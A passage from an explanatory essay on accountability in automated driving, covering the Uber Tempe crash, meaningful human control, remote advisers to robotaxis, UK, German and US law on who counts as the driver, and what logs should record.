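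Vasquez accepted the duty to watch the road, so it is fair to hold her responsible for her part. But she was not solely responsible, because Uber still had a duty to check that she was watching. The idea of a moral crumple zone is most useful here as a criticism of the fact that the blame stopped with her. Whether Uber's managers deserved criminal punishment depends on what each of them knew and on the law of corporate crime.

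### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats first used the term "meaningful human control" in debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, neither of which requires a person to be steering.

One condition, called tracking, is that the system must respond to the relevant human reasons for acting and to the facts that make those reasons apply. A car tracks the reason to protect children if it stops for a school bus that is picking them up but drives past one that is parked and empty.

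The other condition, tracing, requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person who designed or used the system. That person must have understood both what the system could do and that others could rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Some engineers have connected these conditions to the rule about ability and authority. Flemisch and colleagues, for example, relate meaningful human control to both. In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone*, the engineer David Abbink argues that responsibility always belongs to people, never to an "autonomous system", and that users need a realistic chance to intervene.

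Both conditions are hard to apply when the vehicle can reject a remote adviser's suggestions. Tracking doesn't require the vehicle to obey the adviser. In Waymo's example, a car holds off on a suggested path because of a cyclist. The car is responding to a reason the adviser shares, and it does so better than if it had followed the suggestion. Letting the vehicle reject advice can therefore increase human control in this sense, even though it reduces the adviser's authority.

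Tracking can also fail when the software handles the adviser's answer as its designers intended. In the Austin school-bus case, the reason for stopping still applied, but an agent wrongly answered "no" and the software accepted the answer, which made that reason seem irrelevant.

Tracing is harder still, because the necessary knowledge may be split between people. The adviser sees the street but may not know how the car will respond to a "no". The engineers who do know have never seen this street. If nobody understands both the street and the car's response, it is hard to find anyone who meets the condition, even though everyone did their own part reasonably well.

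One remedy is to show advisers the consequence of each answer. When Fong's robot asked about a rock, it included what it would do after a "yes". An agent who reads "if you answer no, the car will pass the bus" understands the decision better and has more reason to look again. The company could also put a named manager in charge of the rule that turns answers into movements, and require that person to review cases where the rule went wrong.

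The adviser's duties should also depend on how the answer affects the car's protections. Shi and colleagues point out that an adviser who marks an area as drivable may lead the software to ignore an object it had detected, and may take the car outside the conditions it was designed for. Because the software then can't reliably avoid collisions, Shi and colleagues require the adviser to keep watching. If the company's queue forces advisers to move straight on to another car, the company has given them a responsibility without the time to meet it.

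These conditions show whether someone is in a position to answer for an outcome. They don't establish that the person did anything wrong or how to divide blame among an adviser, an engineer and a manager.

### Whom the law treats as the driver

Traffic law traditionally gives one person, the driver, both control of the car and responsibility for how it moves. Lawmakers have to decide what happens to that role when software drives, and they have chosen different answers:

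| Rule | Status | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Became law on 20 May 2024; the government plans to implement it fully in the second half of 2027 | The company behind an authorised system, while the system is driving |
| German Road Traffic Act, 2017 amendment | In force since June 2017 | The person who activates the system, who remains the driver |
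| German Road Traffic Act, 2021 amendment | In force since 28 July 2021 | No single driver; the vehicle's keeper, its maker and a technical supervisor have separate duties |
| German regulation on remote driving | In force since 1 December 2025, for five years | The remote driver |
| California's law on notices to robotaxi companies | Passed in 2024, applicable from 1 July 2026 | The manufacturer receives the notice of a traffic violation |
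| Mullin's proposal in the US Congress | Announced on 28 July 2026 | A proposal for federal standards on robotaxi behaviour |

The UK Act creates the role of "user-in-charge" for a person who sits in a position to control the car while an authorised system drives it. That person is not liable for offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If the system asks them to take over and gives them enough time, they become responsible for the driving again when that time runs out. This follows the rule about ability as long as the period is long enough for a person who has not been watching the road to take over. For cars without a user-in-charge, the Act provides for licensed operators.

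A car does not count as travelling autonomously under the Act if someone is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A safety driver like Vasquez would therefore not have had a user-in-charge's immunity. This rule is sensible if the employer sets up the job so that a person can realistically monitor the car. Otherwise, the safety driver keeps a driver's legal duties while doing a job that people are known to do badly.

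German law divides the driver's role more finely. Under the 2017 amendment, drivers may look away from the road but must stay alert enough to take over when the system prompts them. The 2021 amendment allows driverless cars in approved areas if a technical supervisor is available. The supervisor can approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes and can switch the automated system off, but does not have to watch continuously. The supervisor does not become the driver by specifying a manoeuvre, and the law requires the car to check any such manoeuvre and reject it if it would endanger people.

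Germany has separate rules for remote driving because the remote person steers the vehicle. But a person with a steering wheel may only be suggesting which way the software should go around an obstacle. Shi and colleagues propose a classification based on where human input enters the software, which could help decide which rules apply.

In the United States, federal agencies regulate vehicles and the states traditionally regulate drivers, so the rules on the driver's role vary by state. When Uber was testing in Tempe, the state of Arizona required little more than a person, inside or outside the car, who could direct its movement if necessary. An order of 1 March 2018 added requirements for cars with nobody inside, including the ability to reach a minimal risk condition. It did not set similar requirements for cars with a safety driver, and the NTSB criticised Arizona for having no process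 to assess the safety of such tests. The state seems to have assumed that having a safety driver was enough protection.

California's 2012 law on automated vehicles defines the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever causes the system to engage. That definition is awkward for a robotaxi that starts a trip after a passenger taps a phone. The state's newer law lets police send a notice of a violation to the manufacturer without first identifying a driver. A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the driving system as the operator under traffic law. Under that approach, the company that owns the system would be responsible for illegally passing a school bus, even if a remote agent had given the vehicle the wrong answer.

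The California law also requires a driverless car to have a voice link through which emergency workers can reach a remote human operator. If officials tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, the company has two minutes to direct the cars away. These rules give a firefighter some authority over a driverless car, but they work only if the remote operator can get the car to move.

Problems in San Francisco have since brought the subject to Congress. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports that Waymo cars had stalled and needed towing, most notoriously on 4 July. Representative Kevin Mullin proposed a bill setting federal standards to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency workers, driving through crime scenes and obstructing junctions. The city's mayor and its transit and public safety officials supported the bill, according to *San Francisco is taking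 its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). Such standards can hold a company responsible for a blocked ambulance without settling whether a remote agent is a driver. Senator Markey has separately called for federal oversight of the remote staff.

Making the company answerable is practical because the company can change the software, hire more agents and pay compensation, none of which an individual agent can do. But if agents never answer for anything, they have less reason to be careful. Employers can deal with most carelessness through training and discipline, leaving legal penalties for people who knowingly ignore a duty they were able to perform.

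### What a log has to record

None of these rules can be applied fairly if nobody can reconstruct the decision. Few accidents leave as much evidence about both the person and the software as the Tempe crash did. Vasquez told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no alerts and no input at that time. Investigators could also compare the car's sensor records with video of her face and records from a streaming service.

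For shared control, a log has to store the operator's input, the software's input, their weights and the executed command. The executed command alone is of little use. If a car steered 13 degrees left, the operator might have commanded 10 and the software 20, or the operator might have steered against the software throughout. For traded control, the log has to store the time of each request to switch, each acceptance and each actual transfer, because a person can press a button and believe they have control before the software releases it.

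When a vehicle asks for help, investigators need more than the question and the answer:

- the picture as the adviser saw it, including any blurring or missing frames
- the times when the camera took the picture, the adviser saw it, the adviser answered and the vehicle acted
- the software's own estimate before and after the answer, and the plan it would otherwise have followed
- any advice or command that the software rejected, and its grounds for doing so

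The separate times matter because an answer can be right when the adviser gives it and wrong when the car acts. If a bus extends its stop arms two seconds after the picture is taken, an adviser who says they are folded in has made no mistake. With the sensor data and the exact version of the software, engineers could also replay the event with a different answer. If the car would also have driven on after a "yes", the adviser's mistake did not cause the movement.

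German law already requires some record-keeping for cars that rely on a technical supervisor. The keeper must store the commands and information sent to the vehicle from outside, the manoeuvres the supervisor approved, and the delay and capacity of the link. This duty applies when the supervisor intervenes and after accidents and near misses, among other occasions. But the required data does not include the picture the supervisor saw or the software's confidence in its interpretation, so the records may show what the supervisor decided but not whether the decision was reasonable.

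Access to the recorded data matters as much as its content. The NTSB obtained the Tempe data from Uber, which also prepared a playback of the sensor records at the agency's request. An injured person or an accused operator may have much more trouble getting the same data from a company with an interest in the outcome. An independent body could hold a sealed copy, with limits on who may see video of the operator.

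Some of the most important decisions are also made before a vehicle's log begins. Uber's records could show that the software held back the brakes for one second, but the reason was a design choice someone had made long before the drive. To trace such a choice to a person, a company has to record who proposed it, what risks they considered and who approved it. It has to keep the same record when it removes a second operator or changes how much weight the software gives to a human's answer.
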